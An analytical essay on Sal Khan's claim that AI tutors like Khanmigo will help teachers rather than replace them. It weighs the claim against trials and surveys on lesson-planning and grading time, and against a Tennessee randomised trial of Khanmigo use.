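# Sal Khan's view that AI will help teachers rather than replace them

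## What Khan claims about AI and teachers

Sal Khan founded and runs Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that offers free video lessons and practice exercises online. Since 2023 he has argued in a book, a TED talk and many interviews that artificial intelligence will help schoolteachers rather than replace them. He is referring to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to answer in ordinary sentences. Khan expects chatbots to take over much of teachers' planning, grading and record-keeping and to tutor students one at a time, which would give teachers more time with their students.

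Khan's idea grew out of tutoring. In 2004, while working as an analyst at a small hedge fund in Boston, he began helping his twelve-year-old cousin Nadia with maths over the phone. Other relatives soon wanted the same, he recalled in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *How AI is transforming the classroom*, so he wrote practice software for them and then put recorded lessons on YouTube to avoid repeating himself. He set up the nonprofit Khan Academy in 2008 and left his job a year later. By August 2025 it had about 350 staff and cost about $90 million a year to run, most of it from philanthropy, according to his interview on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* (2025).

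In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, the president and chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, emailed Khan to propose working together. According to Khan's *Brave New Words* (2024), OpenAI wanted to launch its next model, GPT-4, alongside a few trusted partners who could show it doing some social good. It also wanted help testing the model, and Khan Academy had thousands of college-level biology questions it could use. At the first demonstration, GPT-4 answered one of these questions correctly, explained the answer and why the other options were wrong, and then wrote eleven new questions of the same kind. About half of Khan's staff wanted to commit fully, while the other half worried about cheating, invented facts and errors in arithmetic. Khan asked those who were worried to write down their fears so that the team could build a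 safeguard against each one.

The product, Khanmigo, came out in 2023 with GPT-4. It has separate functions for teachers and students, and is supposed to lead students towards an answer with hints and questions. A few thousand people had it at first. Edutopia's *How AI Will Impact the Future of Teaching* (2024), an interview with Khan in an education magazine, put the number of students and teachers in the pilot at over 600,000. Four months later, the Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025) gave a lower figure, more than 450,000, with 1.1 million to follow in the next school year.

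Khan has a stake in Khanmigo's success, which gives him good reason to want teachers to welcome it. Sabarinatha (2024) observed in *Can AI Help Improve Learning Outcomes at Scale?* that the narrative of Khan's book is "essentially built around Khanmigo". Khan Academy also reaches much of its audience through school districts. In *Sal Khan*, a podcast episode from the College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT, Khan told the College Board's president that the way to engage students is through their teachers. An organisation in that position would be unlikely to announce that it expected teachers to disappear. However, Khan Academy is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and Khan says that he owns no part of OpenAI and chose the nonprofit form partly so that people would not question his motives. This answers a suspicion of greed but does not remove his stake in Khanmigo.

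### The claim from 2023 to 2026

In his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan promised every student "an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor" and every teacher an equally amazing teaching assistant. He based his case for the tutor on a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that students with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class. On a normal distribution, that would lift an average student to about the 98th percentile. Bloom framed the result as a problem because no school system could afford a tutor for each child, and Khan offered AI as the way to make tutoring affordable.

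Khan gave teachers a much shorter part of the talk. He showed a history exercise on the Spanish-American War in which a student who asks for the answer gets tutoring instead. A teacher can switch the same chatbot to a mode that explains the answer, suggests how to teach the topic and drafts a lesson plan; progress reports and grading were to come later. He said that teachers spend about half their time on this type of work, and that all that energy could "go back to them or go back to human interactions" with students. The first outcome would benefit teachers, who might get home earlier, but it would not give students more time with them. Khan Academy's own account of the talk, *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*, mentions only the second, more time and energy for one-on-one interactions with students.

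*Brave New Words* followed in 2024, with a part on "Teaching in the Age of AI". In a review, Matt Lucky of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center quoted its firmest claim, that "there's no job that is safer in the large-language-model world than teaching". Lucky writes that, in the book, each teacher gets the equivalent of three teaching assistants. Edutopia reported Khan as saying that AI can make teachers "more valuable, not less", but in the book's introduction Khan wrote those words about videos. Videos had replaced parts of the lecture, which freed class time for discussion and hands-on work, and Khan then wondered whether AI "could do the same". The argument therefore predates chatbots and applies to AI by analogy. The analogy is weak in one obvious respect, because a video can only lecture, whereas a chatbot can respond to students, which is much closer to what teachers were supposed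 to do with the time saved.

Khan says that conversation is not the same as a relationship. In *What Khan Academy's Founder Thinks About AI in Education*, a summary of the book, he wrote that he would always choose an amazing teacher without technology over amazing technology without a teacher, because AI will never be able to form human connections with students.

In 2025 Khan made his forecast conditional, saying on Chicago Booth Review's podcast that teaching would become more and more valuable "as long as the teaching role evolves in the right way". Teachers who see themselves only as a source of information already compete with videos and textbooks. He told Masters of Scale that he was "a hundred percent against AI replacing human teachers" and that theirs was "hopefully one of the safest professions", which is more cautious than the book's claim that no job is safer.

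Around the end of 2025, Khan called teaching "one of the safest jobs in an AI world" on the College Board podcast and admitted that he had put too much emphasis on AI two years earlier. He made his most modest claim in PBS News' *Can AI tools transform education for the better?* (2026), an April episode of "Horizons". He said AI could take "some of the non-student-facing burden" off teachers, but that it was no silver bullet and in some areas had not worked as well in classrooms as his team had expected. Over three years, he became more guarded about the technology, but his view of the teacher's role barely changed.

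### Who would do what

Put together from the talk, the book and the interviews, Khan's division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Work | The AI's part | The teacher's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Drafts the year's calendar and the daily lessons from the curriculum and the official standards | Adapts the plan to the class |
| Quizzes and end-of-lesson checks | Drafts them | Decides what to use |
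| Student writing | Comments on drafts, and eventually grades against a rubric | Sets the rubric, reads a share of the papers, stays in charge of the grade |
| Progress | Writes reports and picks out students who are stuck | Talks to those students |
| Help during practice | Gives hints and asks questions | Teaches small groups, holds students to account |
| Confidence and conduct | Alerts the teacher | Encourages students and deals with conflict |

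Khan also wants to change the lesson itself. He favours what educators call a flipped classroom, in which students meet new material at home, through videos and the AI tutor, and spend class time on assignments and discussion. Lecturing would then, as Lucky puts it, "fall out of importance". Khan told the College Board that a classroom in three to five years would just look like a good classroom of today. He described one he had visited in Newark, New Jersey, where five or ten students were working on Khan Academy, another five or ten were doing a project together, and the teacher was giving close help to the rest.

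The main job Khan leaves to people is motivating students, a view he bases on experience with his own products. He estimated on Chicago Booth Review's podcast that only 5 or perhaps 10 percent of students are driven enough to go far alone with such tools. Most need someone to hold them accountable. Garlikov (2026), in *Review of Brave new words*, objects that Khan has mostly studied learners who came to him already wanting to learn. This is a fair objection to the promise of a tutor for every child, but if anything it supports his claim about teachers, because the less a typical student will do with a chatbot unprompted, the more a school needs an adult who can get that student started. Khan gave Masters of Scale an example of how he wants software to involve teachers. If it can tell that a student is discouraged, it should send the teacher over to look her in the eye and say that they believe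 in her, rather than offer a "virtual hug".

Grading does not fit neatly into either column of the table. In 2024 Khan described grading papers and writing lesson plans as "busy work" that teachers do not want. But when Masters of Scale asked about AI grading of essays, he said the technology was not yet good enough. He added that the manager of Khan Academy's own writing tool, a former English teacher, had objected to taking teachers out of the process because she had needed to understand her students' writing. Khan's compromise was for the teacher to grade a different handful of papers each time and so see everyone's work over a term. If the manager is right, grading is partly how a teacher gets to know a student, so a teacher who hands it over may have more time to talk with students but know them less well.

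Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. On the College Board podcast, Khan imagined software that watches the class and advises the teacher through an earpiece. It might tell the teacher to walk past one boy's desk, tell a girl they appreciate her, or change an activity that isn't working. The teacher would still deal with students in person, but the software would notice what needs attention and make some of the decisions. The software would also have a practical limit, since it could report only on work done through it. Jon Cardoso-Silva, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, pointed out that Khan's vision requires students, teachers, parents and administrators all to use the same AI platforms.

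### The argument and the meanings of replacement

Khan argues that AI will take over some of teachers' tasks, giving them more time for students. They will have less planning and grading to do outside class, and during class an AI tutor will help students who would otherwise be waiting for the teacher. Khan thinks this will make teachers more valuable, because they will spend more time on what only a person can do.

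Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. Teachers have to check a chatbot's drafts, which reduces the time saved. They can also use that time for something other than students, and Khan's own forecasts allow for this. The Computer History Museum's report of how he thought teachers would use the time lists richer lesson plans first, before group work and attention to individual students. A teacher who saves three hours on planning and uses them to plan better may well teach better, but not through the extra human contact that is supposed to result. "Valuable" also has two meanings here. Even if teachers matter more to their students, the district that pays their salaries may not want more teachers, or even as many.

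"Replacement" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean classes with no teacher, or fewer teachers for the same number of students, for instance through larger classes. It can also mean that schools use less skilled, cheaper adults instead of qualified teachers, with software supplying the expertise.

Khan's firmest claim is that AI cannot replace the teacher in a classroom. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast, he said he thought such replacement "would be impossible". He makes an exception for people who have no teacher, such as a girl in Afghanistan whom the Taliban keep out of school. Lucky reports that Khan also insists AI will not reduce teacher employment, but this claim is weaker because it is a forecast about what school authorities will choose to do, and the limits of chatbots don't guarantee it. Saving teachers time on planning and grading would not by itself let a school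 manage with fewer adults, since every class still needs one, but saving them time during lessons might, because each teacher could then take a bigger class.

Khan had the most trouble with the question of whether AI would lead schools to use less skilled adults as teachers. Luigi Zingales, an economist and one of the hosts of the Chicago Booth Review podcast, compared it to what Uber did to taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once an app could supply the route. He suggested that teachers would still mind the children, but Khanmigo would take over the work that requires qualifications. Khan conceded that this could be a risk but said he did not expect it to happen. Later, when the other host, Bethany McLean, asked about budget cuts, he promised to argue "very strongly" against any district that used AI to justify less skilled teachers. In his reply to Zingales, however,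 he had described schools where a substitute covers a class for two or three months, or where the sports coach has to teach financial literacy, and presented AI as a way to "raise the floor" for those students. This is plainly an improvement for them, but it also makes it easier for a school to keep such an arrangement. A tool that helps a coach through an emergency will work just as well for a school that has stopped looking for a specialist.

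## Whether AI cuts planning and grading, and where the time goes

Khan Academy built free Khanmigo tools to shorten the work teachers do outside class. With most of them, the teacher types in a few details and the chatbot returns a draft for the teacher to correct.

### What the teacher tools do

*How Khanmigo Can Help ELA Teachers Cut Prep Time*, a Khan Academy blog post for English teachers, describes several of the chatbot's tools. A teacher can enter a grade level and a topic to get a list of discussion questions, which can also serve as essay prompts. Other tools write multiple-choice quizzes and exit tickets (short checks at the end of a lesson), rewrite difficult texts for weaker readers, or draft rubrics, the lists of criteria that teachers grade against. In the lesson planner, the teacher and chatbot edit a plan together, and the plan can draw on Khan Academy's own courses. The teacher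 can also ask for a summary of students' work that shows who needs support.

Khan Academy's page for these tools, *Meet Khanmigo*, advertises "quick first drafts for anything", but the teacher still has to check that the quiz answers are right, that the rubric matches what the class has covered and that the lesson follows from the one before. Khan admits that chatbots "still hallucinate and make errors". When students practise, Khan Academy has the AI compare its answers with a library of verified solutions, which helps with wrong sums but not with an accurate lesson that doesn't suit the class. In the blog post's one example of time saved, Madeline Bartsch, who heads an English department, used to spend an hour on a rubric and now spends 15 minutes. A teacher writes a rubric once per assignment, so this doesn't save 45 minutes every day or even every week.

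In Writing Coach, the teacher sets up an essay assignment with the AI, which then takes the student through brainstorming, an outline and a draft, commenting on particular passages. The student writes the text. The teacher receives the essay with an account of how the student produced it, and can ask the AI about the process. If the student pastes in a passage from elsewhere, the teacher gets a warning and can check the history. Teachers save grading time largely by reading less. Khan said in THE Journal's *What AI Gets Right and How It Will Be Used* that the tool shows them how their students write "without requiring them to comb through every draft".

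### Khan's figures

In the same February 2025 article, Khan wrote that Khan Academy's AI tool for teachers could save "as much as five hours a week". He based this on early feedback from school districts, but did not say how many districts or teachers had responded or how they had counted the hours. "As much as" makes five hours an upper limit, but Khan dropped that qualifier in his next sentence, where he wrote of "five extra hours, week after week".

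Khan gave a bolder figure for grading in November 2024, when he told Edutopia that if teachers could cut the grading of 100 papers on *The Great Gatsby* from 10 or 20 hours to one, students would get feedback sooner. He offered this as a prospect and cited no measurement. The time per paper would fall from 6 or 12 minutes to 36 seconds. An adult who reads about 250 words a minute would get through 150 words in that time, roughly a paragraph, so the teacher would be approving grades for essays they had not read in full.

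Khan's compromise, in which the teacher grades a different handful of papers each time, doesn't fit into the hour either. At 6 to 12 minutes a paper, the teacher can grade five to ten of the hundred in an hour. Students would each have to write ten to twenty essays before the teacher had read one by everyone, which Khan wanted to happen within a term.

### What trials and surveys have measured

The best evidence on planning comes from two randomised trials in England. In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the tool, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the tool. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, followed 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer of 2024. They asked one group to prepare lessons with ChatGPT and the other to avoid generative AI. In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT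 group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation and the other group 81.5, a saving of about 25 minutes, or 31 percent. A panel of experts, who did not know which resources came from which group, found no evidence of a difference in their quality.

The 25-minute figure is probably too low for a teacher's whole week. The researchers counted only science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13), and most of the teachers had other classes. Teachers also tended to use ChatGPT for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing quiz questions, and left the rest of their planning as it was. The model was also old, since NFER, the research foundation that ran the trial, asked teachers to use ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time.

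A newer trial tested Aila, an AI tool built for lesson planning by Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources in England. The teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective from the National Curriculum and activities to match. In the autumn of 2025 the same research foundation studied 464 teachers in 108 primary schools, comparing those who used Aila with those who agreed not to. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, reported in October 2026 in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* that the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, while the others spent three hours and 19 minutes. Quality was again no worse.

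The 49 minutes saved may understate or overstate how much time AI saves teachers. The comparison group could use any AI tool other than Aila, so AI as a whole may save more time than Aila did. But the researchers had asked both groups not to take new resources from Oak's website. Teachers who normally got ready-made lessons there lost that source, and only the Aila group had a replacement from Oak.

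The teachers also used Aila surprisingly little. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, they used it for only about 7 percent of lessons in an average week, and less as the trial went on. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, attribute the entire time saving to those few lessons. If a primary teacher gives about 25 lessons a week, Aila was used for fewer than two of them and would have to save nearly half an hour on each. Yet teachers without Aila spent an average of 8 minutes preparing a lesson. These figures are consistent only if teachers kept Aila for the rare lessons they would otherwise have had to write from scratch. Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, thinks they did, particularly those new to the job. If so, the saving won't grow much when teachers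 use the tool more, because most of their lessons already exist in some form.

American teachers report far larger savings. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) surveyed 2,232 public-school teachers, and those who used AI at least once a week estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Only 32 percent of teachers used it that often, and 40 percent didn't use it at all. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours a week in schools with a policy on AI and 1.7 hours in schools without one.

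Gallup's figure differs from the English ones partly because Gallup added up six kinds of work, including grading and paperwork, while the trials covered lesson preparation. Gallup's 5.9 hours also comes from teachers who had chosen to use AI every week, presumably because it suited them, whereas the trials' averages include teachers who were randomly given a tool and barely used it.

The method of counting matters too. In the Aila trial, teachers kept weekly diaries of the time they spent, and the researchers calculated the saving by comparing the groups. Gallup asked teachers to estimate the saving themselves, which meant imagining how long each task would have taken without AI. They answered to the nearest half hour for each task, and Gallup added up the answers. A teacher who has just said that AI saves time on worksheets is unlikely to then enter zero, so rounding could easily turn several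 small savings into a couple of hours.

Aila offers a direct check on such estimates. When Oak launched it, about 60 teachers in Oak's own research estimated that it saved them around three and a half hours a week, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. The trial found a saving of 49 minutes, less than a quarter of that. The early users may have been unusually keen, but the districts that gave Khan Academy its early feedback probably were too. If Khan's five hours shrank in the same proportion, about 70 minutes would remain. This is a rough guess, but Khan has published nothing firmer.

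*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of an AI lesson planner in Indian schools, falls in between. Teachers there saved an average of two hours a week, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours, so some saved a lot and others probably saved nothing. Much of the saving came from no longer writing out plans by hand in the format the administration required, so a shorter form would also have saved them time.

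### Grading

Khan's most dramatic figure is about grading, a task for which fewer teachers use AI than for preparing lessons. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 16 percent of teachers used AI at least monthly to grade or give feedback, while 37 percent used it that often to prepare lessons. Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) reports that 58 percent of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for this work.

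No More Marking, an organisation that has schools compare pairs of essays instead of marking them one by one, tried letting AI do the comparing. Its leaders wrote on their blog that this was a "viable and time-saving alternative" for many kinds of assessment, Schools Week reported, though they have an interest in the method. Ranking essays this way also gives a school marks but gives students no comments to work with.

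*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help with writing comments on essays in an introductory economics course at an American university. Eleven teaching assistants used the system on 1,366 essays by 354 students. For each item on the rubric, the AI marked the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The assistants could accept, edit or ignore the draft, and no comment reached a student until an assistant had confirmed it. Half the students got AI-assisted feedback on their first assignment and ordinary feedback on their second, and the other half got them in the reverse order.

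The assistants still had to read each essay and approve each comment, and AI did not save them any time. They wrote more feedback with it, 286 words per essay against 157 without. Students' revised drafts improved by about half a standard deviation more when the assistants used AI, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the 70th percentile, but the students did no better on a later test of the same material. The researchers think a smoother interface could speed up the grading, and schoolteachers with a hundred essays and no assistants might be quicker to accept what the AI suggests. Even so, the result is far from the drop Khan describes, from 10 or 20 hours to one.

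### Where the time goes

In its advertisement for Khanmigo, Khan Academy promises teachers less time on preparation "and more time with your students". None of these studies measured time with students. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers told Roy and colleagues that they typically used the saved time for other planning or teaching tasks, or worked less. Teachers who spoke to Gallup mentioned giving more detailed feedback, tailoring lessons to individual students, emailing parents and getting home at a reasonable hour. Emailing a parent or commenting carefully on an essay is a kind of attention, but only some of these activities involve the human contact Khan has in mind.

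Even if teachers gave every saved minute to their students, each student would get little:

| Source | Whose time | Saving per week | Per student in a class of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| THE Journal (Khan) | Teachers in districts that gave early feedback | Up to 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Gallup | US teachers who use AI at least weekly | 5.9 hours | About 12 minutes |
| *Shiksha Copilot* | Teachers in India using an AI planner | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
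| Education Endowment Foundation | English primary teachers assigned to Aila | 49 minutes | About 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Roy and colleagues | English science teachers assigned to ChatGPT, two year groups only | 25 minutes | About 50 seconds |

A secondary teacher usually has several classes, and Khan Academy itself advertises Khanmigo to teachers with "5 classes of 35 students". Ten minutes alone with a teacher every week would be worth having, but five hours divided among 175 students is less than two minutes each.

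Teachers do much of their planning and grading in the evening or at the weekend, when students are at home, so they can't spend any time AI saves then with students. To give students more time with teachers, a school would have to change the timetable, for instance by letting teachers use some of their planning periods to work with small groups. A school that is short of money could instead use those periods to give each teacher another class.

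The free evenings themselves give Khan a better argument. He hopes that AI will reduce burnout and keep more teachers in the job, and the Indian teachers did report less stress. A teacher who stays until June instead of quitting in March gives students far more contact than 50 seconds a week. But no one has yet shown that AI has this effect, and the causes of burnout go beyond planning. Making worksheets faster won't resolve the conflict that 45 percent of teachers reported in Gallup's 2026 survey between what schools expected students to achieve and the circumstances of the students' lives.

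### What teachers learn from planning and grading

The manager of Khan Academy's writing tool objected to taking teachers out of grading, and John Warner, a former writing teacher who taught for more than twenty years, objects to taking them out of planning as well. In *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2025), a forum on Khan's book in the magazine *Education Next*, he writes that "only someone who has not taught would call these lower-level tasks". He argues that a student's writing is the best evidence a teacher has of what the student has learned and how. He compares a writing teacher who outsources grading to a football coach who knows the score but didn't watch the game. He sometimes discussed a draft with a student at length and sometimes said only "Not soup yet", and he knew which was right because he had read that student's earlier work.

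John Bailey, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes Khan's side. He wants AI to lighten the administrative load that distracts teachers from building relationships with students, which he considers their most important work. The two men agree about the relationships but disagree about whether paperwork helps teachers build them or gets in the way. Bailey does not say that grading essays is administrative work, and his argument is much easier to accept for attendance reports than for essays.

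Warner's case is weaker on planning. Bailey cites RAND Corporation research showing that teachers often take ideas from Pinterest and Teachers Pay Teachers, a site where teachers sell each other materials, and that the quality tends to be low. Teachers in the Aila trial also seldom planned a lesson from scratch. A teacher who adapts an AI draft instead of a downloaded worksheet gives up little knowledge of the class. New teachers may be an exception. They saved the most time with Aila, but they also have the most to learn from working out how to plan a lesson themselves. The Education Endowment Foundation warns that handing the whole task to AI could affect teachers' expertise, and the ten-week trial was too short to test this risk.

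On grading, Khan replies that faster feedback lets a teacher assign more writing. There is good evidence that this can help students. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, describes an evaluation in Brazil in which students who got instant AI feedback wrote more practice essays and scored higher on the national college admissions exam. Warner doubts that quick feedback suits writing, which he sees as inherently slow. He also fears that a chatbot urging students towards a finished assignment would spare them the difficulty that teaches them to write. The Brazilian scores are evidence against his view, at least for exam essays.

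But the reply is about how much students learn, while Warner's objection is about what the teacher knows. If students write twice as many essays but the teacher doesn't read them, the teacher won't learn more about any student. Writing Coach comes closer to an answer because its reports cover the brainstorming and the abandoned drafts as well as the finished essay. A teacher who studied the reports could learn more about how a student thinks than from the essay alone. But studying them also takes time, and Khan recommends the tool because it saves teachers from reading all the drafts.

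Chad Hemmelgarn, a high school English teacher in Ohio, told Education Week (2025) that he runs early drafts through AI and gives students the comments to use before they turn in the final copy. The AI catches grammar and spelling errors, which leaves him more time for "intense, personalized feedback". He saves less time than in Khan's example because he still does the grading himself.

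## Whether an AI tutor frees the teacher during class

Khan also expects AI to save teachers time during class, so a school could turn that time into human contact without changing its timetable. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, a 2026 post on Khan Academy's blog, he points out that a teacher with 30 students can't sit next to each of them to catch mistakes as they happen. Khanmigo would give that immediate feedback, and Khan Academy's reports would show who is stuck. The teacher could then motivate a discouraged student or work with a small group.

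Khanmigo frees the teacher's time during class only if students who get stuck ask it instead of the teacher, and if its help is good enough that they don't raise a hand anyway. Each question it handles this way saves the teacher a minute or two. Khanmigo may also help a student by catching a mistake that would have gone unnoticed, but that doesn't save the teacher any time. The same is true of Khan's own example, a mistake the teacher can't get to.

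### The Tennessee trial

Khan Academy had not run its own randomised trial of Khanmigo when its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, spoke to K-12 Dive. She cited the expense and other difficulties. The best evidence comes from an outside study, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which followed students in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight led by a teacher or specialist.

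In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades spent the sessions practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools also included software. Four schools used only maths programs such as Waggle and IXL, ten combined programs with worksheets or small-group teaching, and four used no programs.

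The Khan Academy grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the others, which means their students overtook roughly one extra student in every hundred nationally each term. Over a school year, the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), or 0.08 in the second year, when students practised more. A gain of 0.08 would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The first year's gain was too small to tell apart from zero. Intensive human tutoring adds 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but costs several thousand dollars per student, while the Khan Academy licence cost about $15.

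Students made little use of the AI tutor. In the second year, for which the researchers had records of individual messages, nearly all of them, 96 percent, sent Khanmigo a message at some point. The median student, however, wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. The 563 students had 56,362 sessions with a mistake between them, and in 47,000 of those they sent nothing. Most of the messages they did send took little thought:

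| Kind of message | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types only a number may be doing the minimum, but Khanmigo's questions often need only a number.

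In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026), Jill Barshay, a columnist at the education news site the Hechinger Report, concluded that Khanmigo had added nothing to Khan Academy. The trial can't establish this, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Her conclusion rests on an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, in which an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. Oreopoulos and Low estimated 0.0072 for Tennessee, with a margin of error that includes both figures, so Khanmigo may have contributed a little or nothing.

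The researchers also compared students within the Khan Academy grades. Those who chatted more made slightly more progress, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how many skills each student had mastered. This result is also inconclusive, because if chatting helps students master skills, the adjustment would hide that benefit.

Oreopoulos and Low did not measure how teachers spent their time. Khan wants AI to free teachers for small-group work, but the remedial session in their trial was already a small-group intervention. An adult with six students can see who is stuck, and a student with a question may find it easier to ask that adult than to type. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the tutor's low use mainly to students' reluctance to seek help, but having a teacher within reach may explain part of it, and students in a class of 30 might use the tutor more.

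The chat counts allow a rough guess at how much time the tutor could save the teacher. In the second year, students still in the remedial sessions averaged 2.7 chats a week, so a class of thirty would start about 80. If one in seven chats was a serious request for help, roughly the proportion among messages, and each would otherwise have taken the teacher a minute or two, the teacher would save between 10 and 25 minutes a week. That would be useful, but the true saving is probably smaller because some of those students would never have asked the teacher.

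The programme also required work from adults. *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), the trial's registration, describes plans for compulsory teacher training, a project manager in the district and field visits to check that schools were following the programme. Any time the tutor saved in class would have to be weighed against this work.

### How Khan's account changed

Several months before the trial came out, Khan had conceded that students weren't using Khanmigo much. In April 2026, he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students it was "a non-event" (interview republished by WSB-TV as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. He still expected AI to help, but said "our biggest lever is really investing in the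 human systems".

DiCerbo's more specific reason was that a chatbot can respond only to what students ask, and students aren't good at asking questions. *Learning in the Open*, a Khan Academy blog post from the same month, reported that only about 15 percent of students with access engaged with Khanmigo. The later figure from Tennessee was 96 percent, but students there had compulsory practice time, and a single message was enough to count.

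Chalkbeat also went back to Hobart High School in Indiana, an early adopter featured in a "60 Minutes" report on Khanmigo. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher there, liked the chatbot's encouraging tone, but her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She no longer uses Khanmigo in class. She said that a chatbot doesn't necessarily help students who haven't engaged with the material enough to know what they are looking for. A few of her most advanced students had used AI to learn new topics, but more were using it to find answers, which created extra trouble for teachers.

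Peggy Buffington, the district's superintendent, was more positive. She said students had needed time to learn how to question Khanmigo and had become much better at it. She also liked that they could log in at home and get help with homework without being given the answer. Both accounts could be accurate, since a tool that is little use in a geometry lesson may still help a student in the evening, when there is no teacher to ask. But that help does not free the teacher during class. Musall also noticed that administrators at her school were keener on Khanmigo than teachers were.

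The interview delighted Khan's long-standing critics, including Watters (2026) in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* and the blogger Peter Greene in Curmudgucation's *Sal Khan Still Clueless* (2026). In his follow-up post, Khan objected that some people had taken him to mean AI tutoring had failed. He said he had meant only that the first version hadn't changed learning as much as many had hoped, and that it had worked as intended for students who engaged with it. As evidence for his approach, he cited improved state maths results among students using Khan Academy in Newark, but those results don't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the exercises. He also wrote that Khanmigo "frees up the teacher", but cited no measurement of teachers' time.

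Khan praised the trial when it appeared in August. He told Barshay that its results matched what Khan Academy was seeing internally. He also said he didn't regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it worked, because the early release had done "no harm" and had let his team learn. He told Chalkbeat that the results highlighted "how much motivation matters".

Khan's own post on the trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, was more favourable to his product. He acknowledged that students had used Khanmigo infrequently, but told readers to focus on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.06 or 0.08. He described this as the result for only those students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but the calculation also included students who caught up and left the sessions. The researchers divided the second year's gain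 by the share of time students had taken part, about 61 percent, to estimate the effect of a full year's participation. That estimate is too high if students who left kept any of the benefit.

Khan was right that the comparison was demanding, since 14 of the 18 schools were already using other software. A gain over those programs is a good reason for a district to consider Khan Academy. But the gain reflects the exercises and the chatbot together, and it doesn't measure how many questions Khanmigo will answer in the teacher's place.

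### Khanmigo after the redesign

Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo so that students no longer have to decide to open it. In the new version, as Barshay describes it, Khanmigo appears automatically after a wrong answer and offers to work through the problem with the student. A student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. Schools can switch Khanmigo off. Khan plans to let problems that students redo with its help after a mistake count towards their correct answers. All of Khan Academy's partner districts were due to get the redesign for the 2026–27 school year, too late for the Tennessee trial.

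Khan blamed the low use partly on an interface that waited for students to act, but a result from Tennessee casts doubt on this. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy set the tutor to open by itself shortly after a page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, including after mistakes. The full redesign could still do better, because an open chat window is easier to ignore than an offer of help that arrives just after a wrong answer.

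Oreopoulos and other colleagues tested something closer to it in the same district, using their own maths program. Their chatbot appeared without being asked, and students could move on only after answering correctly. Chalkbeat reported that students with the chatbot worked more slowly but got more answers right, and did slightly better on similar problems without AI a week later. The later gain was uncertain. Requiring correct answers also removes much of the choice students have in Khanmigo.

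In its own tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy found modest improvements in Khanmigo's help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of a student's recent work raised the rate of correct answers on the next problem by 3.4 percent. A review of earlier skills that the student had not yet mastered raised it by 2.7 percent. This measure is useful because a student who gets the next problem right alone is less likely to need the teacher. But the tests covered conversations that had already started, and in Tennessee most sessions with a mistake included no such conversation.

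Dan Meyer, a former maths teacher who now develops classroom software at the education company Amplify, doubts that better timing will be enough. In *AI in Education #6*, an interview published by the British maths software company Eedi, he argued that deciding when to step in depends on knowing the student. A teacher can remember yesterday's lesson and judge whether a particular student needs encouragement or should be left to struggle. Khanmigo now has more information about a student's recent exercises, but that is only a small part of what Meyer means by knowing the student.

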